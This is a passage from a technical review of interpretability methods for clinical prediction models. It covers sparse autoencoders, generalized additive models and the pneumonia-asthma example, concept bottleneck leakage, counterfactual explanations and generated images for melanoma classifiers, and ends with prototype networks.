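Here dⱼ is the direction in which unit j moves the reconstruction, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, which keeps most units at 0. A higher λ leaves fewer units active. Another version, *TopK*, drops the penalty and keeps only the K most active units for each token.

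Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's units by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. The autoencoder's training objective doesn't include clinical concepts or the network's predictions, so researchers have to test separately whether a name is right and whether the unit affects the output. In concept bottleneck models, by contrast, developers choose the concepts before training.

The usual test sets a unit to 0 and runs the rest of the network. Since ĥ is never a perfect copy of h, replacing h with the edited reconstruction would change the output even if the unit did nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the edit to the original activity:

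h′ = h + Σ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ) × dⱼ

where z′ⱼ is the edited value. The reconstruction error then stays the same before and after the edit.

### Units in a health-record model

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND, a small transformer that reads a patient's coded medical events and generates possible later ones. They rewrote its 384 activity values as 3,072 units, with 16 active at a time.

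At the input, almost half of the units responded to a single type of event. By layer 6, the average unit responded to about 30. The unit that best predicted death on its own responded most strongly to high troponin, a marker of heart damage, but also to a high white blood cell count.

Sainsbury and colleagues then trained logistic regressions to predict death, using the units, the original activity or simple counts of the events as inputs. They used two intensive-care databases (eICU and MIMIC-IV) and an outpatient one (INSPECT). The table shows the AUROCs.

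| Data | Autoencoder units | Original activity | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

On two of the three datasets, the units predicted death less well than a count of events did. With complete hospital records, they reached 0.997 or more, but those records include events such as comfort-care orders, which reveal that a patient is dying. The INSPECT comparison is also uncertain because it included only 41 deaths.

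These regressions show what information the units contain. To test whether FlatASCEND uses that information, Sainsbury and colleagues looked at warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and so raises a laboratory value called INR. The records the model generates show some of this rise. If certain units help produce it, suppressing them should make the rise smaller.

Four experiments compared the effect of suppressing units associated with high INR with that of suppressing random units. The largest effect was a reduction of 0.140 in the model's estimate of the warfarin effect, compared with an average reduction of 0.055 for random sets. But some of the random sets had effects about as large, and none of the four results was statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the units correlate with clinical concepts and with death, but not that they produce the model's behavior.

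### Units with a place in time

Intensive-care problems develop over hours and involve several measurements, so a unit for a single token may be too narrow to describe them. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed units that each cover a few variables and up to four time periods. One unit might represent falling blood pressure together with increasing doses of a drug meant to raise it.

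They applied the method to five networks that use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death, readmission or a long stay. The data covered 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The autoencoder first learned to reconstruct each network's activity. A separate selector then learned which units were enough to reproduce the network's prediction for each patient.

Setting units to 0 in order of importance made the predictions steadily worse, and more so than doing it in random order. This is evidence that the selected units affect predictions, which Sainsbury and colleagues could not establish for the units they selected. The evidence is stronger for the ranking as a whole than for the role of any particular unit.

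Yeo and colleagues also traced the units back to the patient's measurements and ran a deletion test. They replaced the highest-scoring measurements with the nearest other values from the same patient. On four of the five networks, this changed the predictions more than deletion guided by integrated gradients or other standard methods. On the fifth, integrated gradients scored 0.067 and the new method only 0.016. As with other deletion tests, a suppressor variable could also get a high score.

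Four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 of the units' labels, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The units were readable partly by design, because training rewarded units that drew on a single organ system. When the time windows and the organization by organ system were removed, a measure of how much units drew on a single system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, but the deletion results hardly changed. Less readable units can therefore describe the network's activity about as faithfully, and the clear clinical concepts are partly a product of the autoencoder's design.

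### Suppressing the habits of documentation

A model trained on clinical notes can learn from features that don't describe the patient's condition, such as section headings, line breaks and the placeholders that replace names. These features may predict death at one hospital because of how its doctors write, but cause wrong predictions at another.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used sparse autoencoders to find and suppress such artifacts. Their models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, predicted death within 30 days of leaving the hospital from 49,832 discharge notes. Another language model labeled each unit from the ten passages that activated it most. If it called a unit an artifact unrelated to death in all three of three attempts, Mu and Chen subtracted that unit's contribution from the activity:

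h′ = h − Σ zⱼ × dⱼ, summed over the artifact units

They then trained the later layers on the altered activity. In the best case, ClinicalBERT's AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.858. Across eight comparisons with ordinary training, AUROC rose significantly in four, rose slightly in one and fell slightly in three. No comparison showed a significant improvement in the area under the precision-recall curve, which matters because fewer than 4% of the patients died. The predicted probabilities became more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons.

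When Mu and Chen suppressed the units labeled as artifacts, the models' predictions improved. Suppressing an equal number of units labeled as related to death made predictions worse, so the labels carried some information about which units help. Deleting the visible artifacts from the text before training is simpler and worked nearly as well in the best case, with an AUROC of 0.855 compared with 0.858 for suppressing units, but it did not raise the AUROC in the other three settings.

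The main reason to suppress artifacts is to make a model work at hospitals with different documentation habits, but this benefit remains untested. Mu and Chen also evaluated the models on older notes, but these came from the same hospital. They acknowledge that some apparent artifacts may contain valid clinical information.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead strengthened clinical concepts. They combined autoencoder units into one direction for each diagnostic category and added these directions to the activity of language models. In Qwen models, this produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases. The directions can influence a diagnosis, but the gain is small given how easily probes can detect the same categories.

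### How far can the units be trusted?

A sparse autoencoder can find different units each time it is trained. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs from three random starting points, only 21% of the layer-6 units had a close match in every run. A statement such as "the model has a unit for high troponin" may therefore describe one run of the autoencoder rather than the model. Yeo and colleagues report better stability, with an average similarity of 0.724 between matched units after retraining and 77% overlap in the variables those units cover. The average can still hide individual units that changed completely.

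*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) summarizes two related problems. A concept can split into several narrower units, or a narrow unit can absorb part of a broader one. For example, a general unit for pneumonia might stay inactive in a patient with viral pneumonia because a more specific unit is active instead. A doctor who saw the inactive general unit could wrongly conclude that the model had missed the pneumonia.

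Naming what a unit represents takes judgment, and researchers often use another model to do it. *MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma, a medical image and language model, to name and check 21 units in a model that links medical images to text. Mu and Chen used a labeling model to classify units as artifacts or not, and its answers matched across three runs for 88% to 93% of units, though one model can repeat the same error. The labeling model also classified 71% to 80% of all units as related to death, which seems too many for the label to be informative.

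A stricter check uses the unit's name to predict when it will be active in new examples, including ones chosen to be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly tested the ten best units for each category on notes from a neighboring category, such as respiratory notes for circulatory units. On average, fewer than one of the ten was active. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend comparing with untrained networks, because some standard interpretability scores are about as high for networks with random weights. A high score on such a measure is therefore no evidence that the units reflect anything the network learned.

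Information lost in reconstruction also limits the method. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the units contain less information than the original activity, which probably explains much of the gap in Sainsbury and colleagues' table. More specialized training can reduce the loss. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers, and these explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in a language model's activity than general-purpose autoencoders did. Subtracting single units, as Mu and Chen did, also preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, but any mechanism in that part remains invisible.

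The main practical objection to autoencoders is that simpler methods often do as well. Peng and colleagues review a comparison of classifiers on 113 tasks that required detecting a known concept in text. Classifiers using autoencoder units did not outperform logistic regression on the original activity, even with scarce or noisy data. In another comparison, asking a language model to include a concept in its answer worked better than strengthening the corresponding unit. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoder research a lower priority after such results.

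Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a known concept, while autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. This is a good argument for using them in audits, because a hospital can build a probe for age or sex but may not suspect that its model relies on line breaks. If an autoencoder suggests that it does, the hospital can remove the line breaks from the notes and measure the effect directly, without trusting the label given to the autoencoder's unit.

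### From the network to the disease

Mu and Chen's results give an idea of what researchers might learn if they overcame all these problems and knew exactly how a clinical model computes its predictions. In ClinicalBERT, a unit for palliative care raised the predicted log-odds of death by an average of 0.18, and a unit for walking independently lowered them by 0.29. These figures are fast approximations, but in a check on 30 notes, the approximation ranked units almost exactly as removing them one at a time did.

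This is a plausible and useful account of the model, but not of what causes patients to die. Doctors offer palliative care to patients who are already dying, and healthier patients find it easier to walk. Removing the unit lowers the model's estimate of a patient's risk of death, but refusing that patient palliative care would not lower the risk itself.

Better tools would not close this gap. In the earlier example, gene activity could advance a tumor, or the tumor could change gene activity, and either process could produce exactly the same records. Training on those records with the same random starting weights would produce the same network in both cases, including its hidden units. Researchers could not learn which process had occurred in the patients by patching that network.

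A network's computation is closer to the clinical mechanism when the network is designed to estimate a treatment's effect. Conan applied probes and related tools to small networks of this kind, partly to see how they process treatments and confounders. If such a network ignored the severity of a patient's illness, its estimate would be suspect. But even if it handled severity correctly, an unrecorded confounder could make the estimate wrong.

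## Do models built to be readable avoid the problem?

Developers can train a model simple enough to read directly, instead of explaining a network after training it. The model's curves, points or rules are the steps of its calculation, so they can't misrepresent it as a post hoc explanation can. But a reader who wants to learn about moderation, mediation or causes still has to work out what those curves and points mean.

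### Models that add up curves

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) gives it a curve instead, so the predicted risk can, for example, stay flat until age 50 and then rise. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, also include terms for some pairs of features:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the surface for features i and j, which analysts plot as a heat map. The model adds up the heights of the curves and surfaces at the patient's values. In a model of death from pneumonia, being under 50 contributed about −0.25 to the total, and being 85 or older contributed about +0.35. An increase of 1 in the total multiplies the odds of death by 2.7.

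Caruana and colleagues choose the pairs by first fitting the single-feature curves, then ranking every pair of features by how well it accounts for the remaining errors. They decide how many of the top pairs to keep by cross-validation, which tests each version of the model on patients left out of its training. The pneumonia data had 46 features and therefore 1,035 pairs, and the final model used 10 of them. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large pretrained models to find the pairs instead.

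One of the ten pairs was age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, the predicted risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest in the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers. A reader can see this possible moderation on the heat map without computing interaction scores afterwards. But the model can't include interactions among three features or between pairs other than those ten, so a missing term is weak evidence that two features don't interact.

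### Point scores and rules

A sparse risk score is simpler still. CURB-65, which doctors use for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Experts wrote many such scores by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the features and points using patient records, with a penalty for each feature it adds.

GAMs, scores and rules are closely related. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes GAMs whose curves consist of flat steps, with a penalty on the number of steps. Such a model can be rewritten as a decision tree that tests each feature at most once before giving a prediction. But steps can lose information. When Caruana and colleagues replaced continuous values such as age with ranges chosen by medical experts, the AUROC of their pneumonia model fell by about 0.01.

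A point score adds the same number of points for high urea in every patient, so it has no interactions on its own scale. A tree can split on urea in older patients but not in younger ones, which looks as if age moderates the effect of urea. But the algorithm may have had too few younger patients to justify another split.

### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a method that produces if-then rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

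According to Caruana and colleagues, the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was correct as a forecast under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home.

The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they didn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. So they chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but with a weight they could see and change.

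Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pair terms on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and tested it on the other 4,352. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the original project had not recognized these effects as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

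Intensive care is a mediator here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma doubles the risk of death from 10% to 20% under ordinary care, but that intensive care lowers it to 6%. The model has no feature for intensive care, so its asthma term combines the harm of asthma with the benefit of the treatment that asthma leads to, and reflects the difference between 6% and 10%. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the 20% risk under ordinary care. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, that risk could not be learned from these hospitals' data, however many patients the data covered.

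The readable model made the error easy to find, but the explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treated asthma. The asthma term could have looked the same if patients with asthma had instead gone to a doctor sooner. Reviewers are likely to question only the patterns that surprise them, so they may miss a misleading curve that fits their expectations.

Correcting the model raises the same difficulty. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the new value is the expert's judgment. If developers drop asthma and retrain the model, correlated features such as wheezing may take over part of its effect.

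Other curves in the model also required outside knowledge to interpret. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The dataset apparently listed all normal heart rates as 0. The curve for age jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and different treatment of very old patients the second, but they can't rule out overfitting.

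### Rudin's argument and the price in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for using readable models instead of deep networks in high-stakes decisions. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, says her argument rests on two claims. The first is that post hoc explanations are often unfaithful to the model and can mislead the people who rely on them. The second is that readable models aren't necessarily less accurate, because developers can make up much of the difference with better data and more careful feature selection.

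The failures of SHAP and integrated gradients described in earlier sections support the first claim. Grote points out that the second claim is empirical, so a new kind of network could refute it. The answer so far depends mainly on the type of data.

In Caruana and colleagues' comparison on tabular data, the GAM with pair terms predicted death from pneumonia better than boosted trees (AUROC 0.858 and 0.849) and predicted hospital readmission about equally well (0.783 and 0.784). The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, and the GAM closed most of that gap. However, the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check, although a doctor can look at the few that matter most for one patient.

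*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger comparison, with 25.8 million mental health visits by 3.1 million people. An existing logistic regression used about 100 predictors, while the newer models could use about 1,500, including the timing and frequency of diagnoses and prescriptions over five years. The table shows how well three models predicted a suicide attempt within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist. The last three columns concern the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk.

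| Model | AUROC | Share of all attempts found | Average predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, about 100 predictors | 0.848 | 16.0% | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 17.2% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Combination of regression, random forest and network | 0.858 | 18.2% | 12.3% | 11.1% |

In a Q&A with Healio, a medical news site, Shortreed concluded that "simpler and more understandable models are preferred". The small differences in AUROC support this, but the regression overestimated the risk of the highest-risk group by almost half, while the network's estimate was nearly right. A health system that uses the regression would need to recalibrate it before showing its risk estimates to doctors.

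Smaller studies of suicide risk are less conclusive. In *Evaluating Machine Learning for Predicting Youth Suicidal Behavior*, O'Reilly, Fazel and colleagues followed 34,528 young people in Stockholm. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.77 and a random forest 0.80, but the study had only 284 events, too few to detect a difference of this size. In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026), deep learning and random forests lost accuracy on patients from outside the training data, while a combination of two simpler methods remained stable. The researchers had chosen those two methods partly because they did well on the test data, so their stability is less surprising.

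*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu et al., 2025) cites an analysis of 145 comparisons on tabular clinical data, which found that machine learning had no higher AUROC than logistic regression on average. The paper adds that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, which helps explain why complex models perform worse than expected on small datasets.

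Pretrained models for tables could change this. The best known, TabPFN, is a transformer trained on many other tables to learn how features tend to predict outcomes. It takes a new dataset's records as input and predicts outcomes without further training, so it needs fewer patients. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a general benchmark in which one version of TabPFN clearly outperformed carefully tuned tree models.

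The clinical results are mixed. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (2026) compared models on eight hospital datasets. TabPFN and boosted trees did best, while most of the other deep networks were unstable and sometimes did worse than simple baselines. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found no clear gain from pretraining.

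*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) suggests that dataset size may matter. The newer TabPFN-3 scored 0.007 to 0.016 higher than boosted trees on three small datasets (diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer), but these leads were within the variation between runs. It scored about 0.03 lower than boosted trees on the intensive-care databases MIMIC and eICU.

Boosted trees aren't readable either, so none of these results directly measures how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* (2026) comes closer. With the same ten predictors, TabPFN had an average AUROC of 0.822 and logistic regression 0.728. This is the largest gap in any of these studies, but the sample was small and the results varied widely between groups of patients. A GAM might have narrowed the gap, because it can fit curves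 that logistic regression misses.

Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior for images and text. A single pixel has no clinical meaning, so a curve for each pixel would be neither accurate nor readable. Grote notes that the first studies in which models matched medical experts at diagnosing from images all used deep learning.

The evidence on time series is mixed. Shortreed and colleagues gained little from detailed information about timing. But in Sainsbury and colleagues' study of a health-record transformer, the network's internal activity predicted death better than simple counts of events. Continuous recordings, such as electrocardiograms, are more like images because single measurements mean little on their own.

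### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* is meant to make a deep network readable on tasks where a simple model would fail. Its first stage is a network that estimates named clinical findings from the input, such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. The second stage, often a logistic regression, predicts the outcome from those findings alone. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

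The first stage usually passes on probabilities, which can carry information unrelated to the named finding. Researchers call this *leakage*. Suppose all the patients in a dataset have a lung infiltrate, a cloudy area on the X-ray. Half of the images come from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds. These patients have a 30% risk of death, and the others have a 10% risk. If the second stage received only the information that an infiltrate was present, it would predict 20% for everyone.

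Now suppose that the first stage gives the infiltrate a probability of 0.9 on portable images and 0.8 on the others. The second stage can learn

risk = 0.10 + 2 × (probability of infiltrate − 0.8)

The model then predicts the correct 30% and 10%. The doctor sees an explanation that one patient is more likely to have an infiltrate, although both have one and the real difference is the machine. If a radiologist correctly sets the probability of an infiltrate to 1, the predicted risk jumps to 50%, which is less accurate than the original prediction.

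Leakage can happen even if developers finish training the first stage before the second, because the probabilities already contain some information about the rest of the image. When developers train both stages together to predict the outcome, they also push the first stage to encode extra information in the probabilities that helps with that prediction. One warning sign is that the second stage predicts better from the estimated findings than from the radiologists' labels.

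Developers can prevent most leakage by training the second stage on the radiologists' labels. If the list of findings leaves out something important, the model then loses accuracy, as with the 20% prediction for everyone. Developers can restore the accuracy by adding an unnamed channel between the two stages, but that channel is not readable.

Every prediction from a concept bottleneck passes through the findings because the developers built the model that way. Even without leakage, this doesn't show that the findings mediate outcomes in patients. Fluid around the lungs, for example, may contribute to a patient's death, or it may only be a sign of the disease that does.

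### Strong and moderate readability

Grote calls simple models such as regressions and decision trees *strongly* interpretable by design, and deep networks with readable components *moderately* interpretable. Concept bottlenecks belong to the moderate kind. Grote doubts that strong interpretability is feasible for many medical tasks and considers the moderate kind more promising.

The main example is a network by Barnett, Rudin and others that predicts whether a breast lesion is malignant. It compares parts of a new mammogram with typical examples it has learned, much as a radiologist compares a case with earlier ones. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and training penalized the network for relying on other areas. The radiologists had an AUROC of 0.91, and the network had one of about 0.84.

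Grote describes this as close to the radiologists, but the gap is several times larger than the differences between the suicide-risk models. Grote also acknowledges that it is unclear how well an unrestricted network would have done on the same images, so the design's effect on performance is unknown. BagNets are a more favorable example. They score small patches of an image separately and add up the scores. They came close to leading networks at recognizing everyday objects, and a map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed.

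The distinction is useful, but Grote bases his preference for moderate interpretability mostly on image models. For tabular data, strong interpretability is often feasible with little loss of accuracy. Moderately interpretable models also still rely on a deep network for the hardest step. In the mammography model, a doctor can see which earlier example the network matched to a lesion, but not which properties made the two similar. Grote concedes that there is no sharp line between this kind of built-in explanation and a post hoc one.

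### Exact curves and wrong conclusions

The model in the earlier blood-pressure example, which corrects each reading for the patient's age, is already readable. Plotted as a GAM, its curve for age is a straight line that falls from +0.5 at age 40 to −0.5 at age 70, even though the disease is equally common at every age. These heights equal the marginal SHAP values for age, as they would in any GAM without pair terms, provided each curve averages zero and the SHAP values use the same scale. Reading the curve avoids the errors of estimating SHAP values, but it still gives credit to the same suppressor variables.

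*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* concludes that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret, a view for which it cites Rudin among others. Haufe and colleagues extend the objection to GAMs, sparse models and decision trees. They argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its features are related in the data. A sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, but any of them could still be a suppressor.

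This objection means that inspecting a model isn't enough to learn which features are related to the disease. It doesn't refute Rudin's argument that people should be able to inspect and correct a model, as they did with asthma.

Pair terms add another ambiguity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that different sets of curves can describe the same function. Suppose a treatment and a biomarker together raise the chance of recovery by 0.4, but neither has any effect alone. An analyst can plot this as two flat curves and a pair term, or as two curves that each rise by 0.2 and a smaller pair term that makes up the difference. Both versions give the same prediction for every patient.

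A common rule settles the choice by making each pair term average zero for every value of either feature. Suppose that having the biomarker is unrelated to treatment. The treatment curve then rises by 0.2 if half of the patients have the biomarker, and by 0.36 if 90% do. Two hospitals could therefore publish different treatment curves even though the treatment works identically in both.

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose PatternGAM as a remedy for suppressors. They start by applying the Pattern score to each feature's curve instead of to the feature itself:

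aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), output) / Var(output)

In the blood-pressure example, *a* is 1 for blood pressure and again 0 for age. Because the raw curves can have any scale, Clark and colleagues then fit a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the height of its curve as the only input. This keeps the shape of the curve but stretches, flattens or flips it to match the feature's own association with the outcome, so the age curve becomes flat.

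Clark and colleagues used the method on data from the intensive-care database MIMIC-IV to sort the features used to predict death by their role. Some were suppressors, which had no association with death on their own. Others had a weak association that the model used in the opposite direction. A third group predicted death individually but had almost no influence once the model included the other features. They call a feature in this third group an "indirect cause", but a feature that only shares a common cause with death could show the same pattern.

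The corrected curves no longer add up to the model's prediction, so they are better for studying the data than for checking how the model reached a result. They also show associations rather than causal effects. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma died less often than other patients, so PatternGAM would still associate asthma with lower risk.

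## What do counterfactuals, examples and written reasons explain?

Besides giving a score or a curve, a program can explain a prediction by showing a doctor what would have to change for the prediction to be different, showing earlier patients who resemble the current patient, or giving a written argument for the prediction.

### The smallest change that lowers the predicted risk

A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to a patient's record that would change the model's output. Finding one is an optimization problem. If x is the patient's record and f is the model, the computer searches for the record x′ that minimizes

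distance = Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ, subject to f(x′) ≤ target

Here sⱼ is the typical spread of feature j, which puts changes in blood pressure and age on a common scale. For neural networks, developers often minimize distance + λ × (f(x′) − target)² instead, because this lets them use the network's gradients. They raise λ until the prediction is close enough to the target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts kidney disease from insulin treatment (1 for yes, 0 for no) and systolic blood pressure:

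log-odds = −3 + 1.5 × insulin + 0.05 × (pressure − 120)

A patient who takes insulin and has a blood pressure of 150 has log-odds of 0, or a 50% risk. The doctor asks what would bring the risk below 30%. The spread of blood pressure is 15 points, and switching insulin on or off counts as a distance of 1.

| Change | Predicted risk | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stop insulin | 18% | 1.00 |
| Lower the pressure from 150 to 133 | just under 30% | 1.13 |
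| Both | 9% | 2.13 |

The computer returns "stop insulin". If the analyst had used a spread of 20 points, lowering the pressure would have had a distance of 0.85, and the computer would have returned that instead.

Stopping insulin would lower the predicted risk but not the real one. As in the earlier example, diabetes leads to both insulin treatment and kidney disease, so the patient would be left with untreated diabetes. Developers can prevent counterfactuals from changing insulin, age and other features that a patient can't or shouldn't change. A counterfactual limited to feasible actions is called *recourse*, but a feasible action may still have no effect on the disease.

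Haufe and colleagues note that people who use recourse typically assume it will change the real outcome as well as the model's output. They object that when a disease causes a symptom, treating the symptom won't cure the disease. In their blood-pressure example, with the numbers used earlier, the disease raises pressure by 15 points, and the model correctly detects it in a 40-year-old with a pressure of 135. A drug that lowered the pressure to 120 would change the prediction to "no disease", but the patient would still be ill.

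An analyst looking for a change that lowers the real risk needs to know whether the feature affects the outcome and how the patient's other features would respond. In the earlier example, each unit of body-mass index added 0.1 percentage points of risk directly and 0.2 through blood pressure. A counterfactual that lowers body-mass index by 5 units and leaves blood pressure as recorded lowers the predicted risk by 0.5 points. Actually losing that weight would also lower blood pressure, reducing risk by 1.5 points in total. A search based only on the model could therefore choose a less effective change over weight loss.

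A *causal counterfactual* includes these responses. The analyst uses a causal model to infer the unrecorded influences on this patient, changes one variable, and recalculates everything that depends on it. The analyst must still choose carefully what to change and what to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her. Changing only her credit would not either. The smallest counterfactual that gets her the loan therefore changes both, which suggests that both caused the rejection, although the bank never checked her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues correctly identify her gender as the cause by changing it while holding fixed that she did not fail a credit check.

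Counterfactuals are more reliable as tests of the model itself. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) suggest in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* that switching a patient's group, for example from male to female, is one way to check for unfairness.

Such tests can also reveal moderation in the model if the analyst makes the same change in different patients and compares the results, as with individual what-if curves. A counterfactual for a single patient isn't enough. Moderation in the model may not reflect moderation of the real treatment effect, and counterfactuals can't show mediation without a causal model.

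### Images that would change the diagnosis

An image classifier's features are pixels, and the smallest change that reverses its diagnosis is often faint noise that a doctor cannot interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate realistic images that the classifier would label differently. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes the use of one such generator, StylEx, on classifiers of eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays.

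In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one was modeled on the winner of a competition. They used one collection of 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument) and another of 889 taken with ordinary cameras.

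DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image collection, ten in all. From each original image, the generator produced one version that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Training allowed the generator to change an attribute only if the change moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which image was which. From each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words. The differences they noted most often across thousands of images indicate what each classifier relies on.

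| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, with one exception | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant in three classifiers (dermatoscope images) | Yes |
| More colors in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Not in diagnostic guidelines |
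| Pinker image | Differs between classifiers | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant (ordinary photographs) | No |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. In the table, only ModelDerm, one of the academic classifiers, treated darker lesions as more benign, and it did so in dermatoscope images. Its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs.

Color is easy to change without a generator, so DeGrave and colleagues could check one finding directly. They shifted the color of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. As the generated images had suggested, a pink tint made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant. A clinic could therefore get different diagnoses by changing its lighting or camera settings. The researchers could not check most of the other attributes this way, because no reliable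 technique could, for example, add an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. They also couldn't tell whether the darker surrounding skin represented skin tone or poor lighting, since the generator may mix the two.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, measured this mixing in a generator with a separate setting for each of seven signs on a melanoma checklist. When they turned up the pigmentation setting, a second network's reading of pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its reading of another sign, a blue-whitish veil, rose by 7.2. A classifier's response to the pigmentation setting may therefore partly be a response to the veil.

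Rahman and colleagues also trained control classifiers to recognize one known sign each, to test whether such an audit finds what a classifier uses. At first, the audit of a classifier trained to recognize the veil pointed to blood vessels and pigmentation instead, because the training images with and without a veil also differed in other signs. After the researchers matched the training images on the other signs, the audit identified the correct sign for all 16 new controls, which covered four signs. But classifiers trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses also responded significantly to some settings, so a significant response isn't enough to show that a classifier uses a sign.

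The main finding about pigmentation held up. Increasing the pigmentation setting raised the predicted log-odds of melanoma in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection, by an average of 3.12. This response was about four times that of the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, after adjusting for differences in output scale.

Generated images can't show mediation in the disease, because a lesion's appearance is largely a result of the disease, and lightening a melanoma would not treat it. The images could show an interaction in the classifier if an analyst made the same change to different lesions and compared its responses. But if the generator also changed the veil in only some of the lesions, the result would look like an interaction even if the classifier had none.

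### Prototypes and similar patients

Explanations by example come in two forms. A *prototype network* compares each new patient with a few typical cases and bases its prediction on the similarities. A common version computes

similarityₖ = exp(−‖h(x) − pₖ‖²)

log-odds = β₀ + Σ wₖ × similarityₖ

Here h(x) is the network's internal activity for the patient, and pₖ is prototype k, a point in the same internal space. Developers usually place each prototype at the activity of a real training case, so that doctors can look at that case. If a patient has a similarity of 0.8 to a prototype with a weight of 2, that prototype adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the log-odds. The mammography network that Grote discusses works this way.

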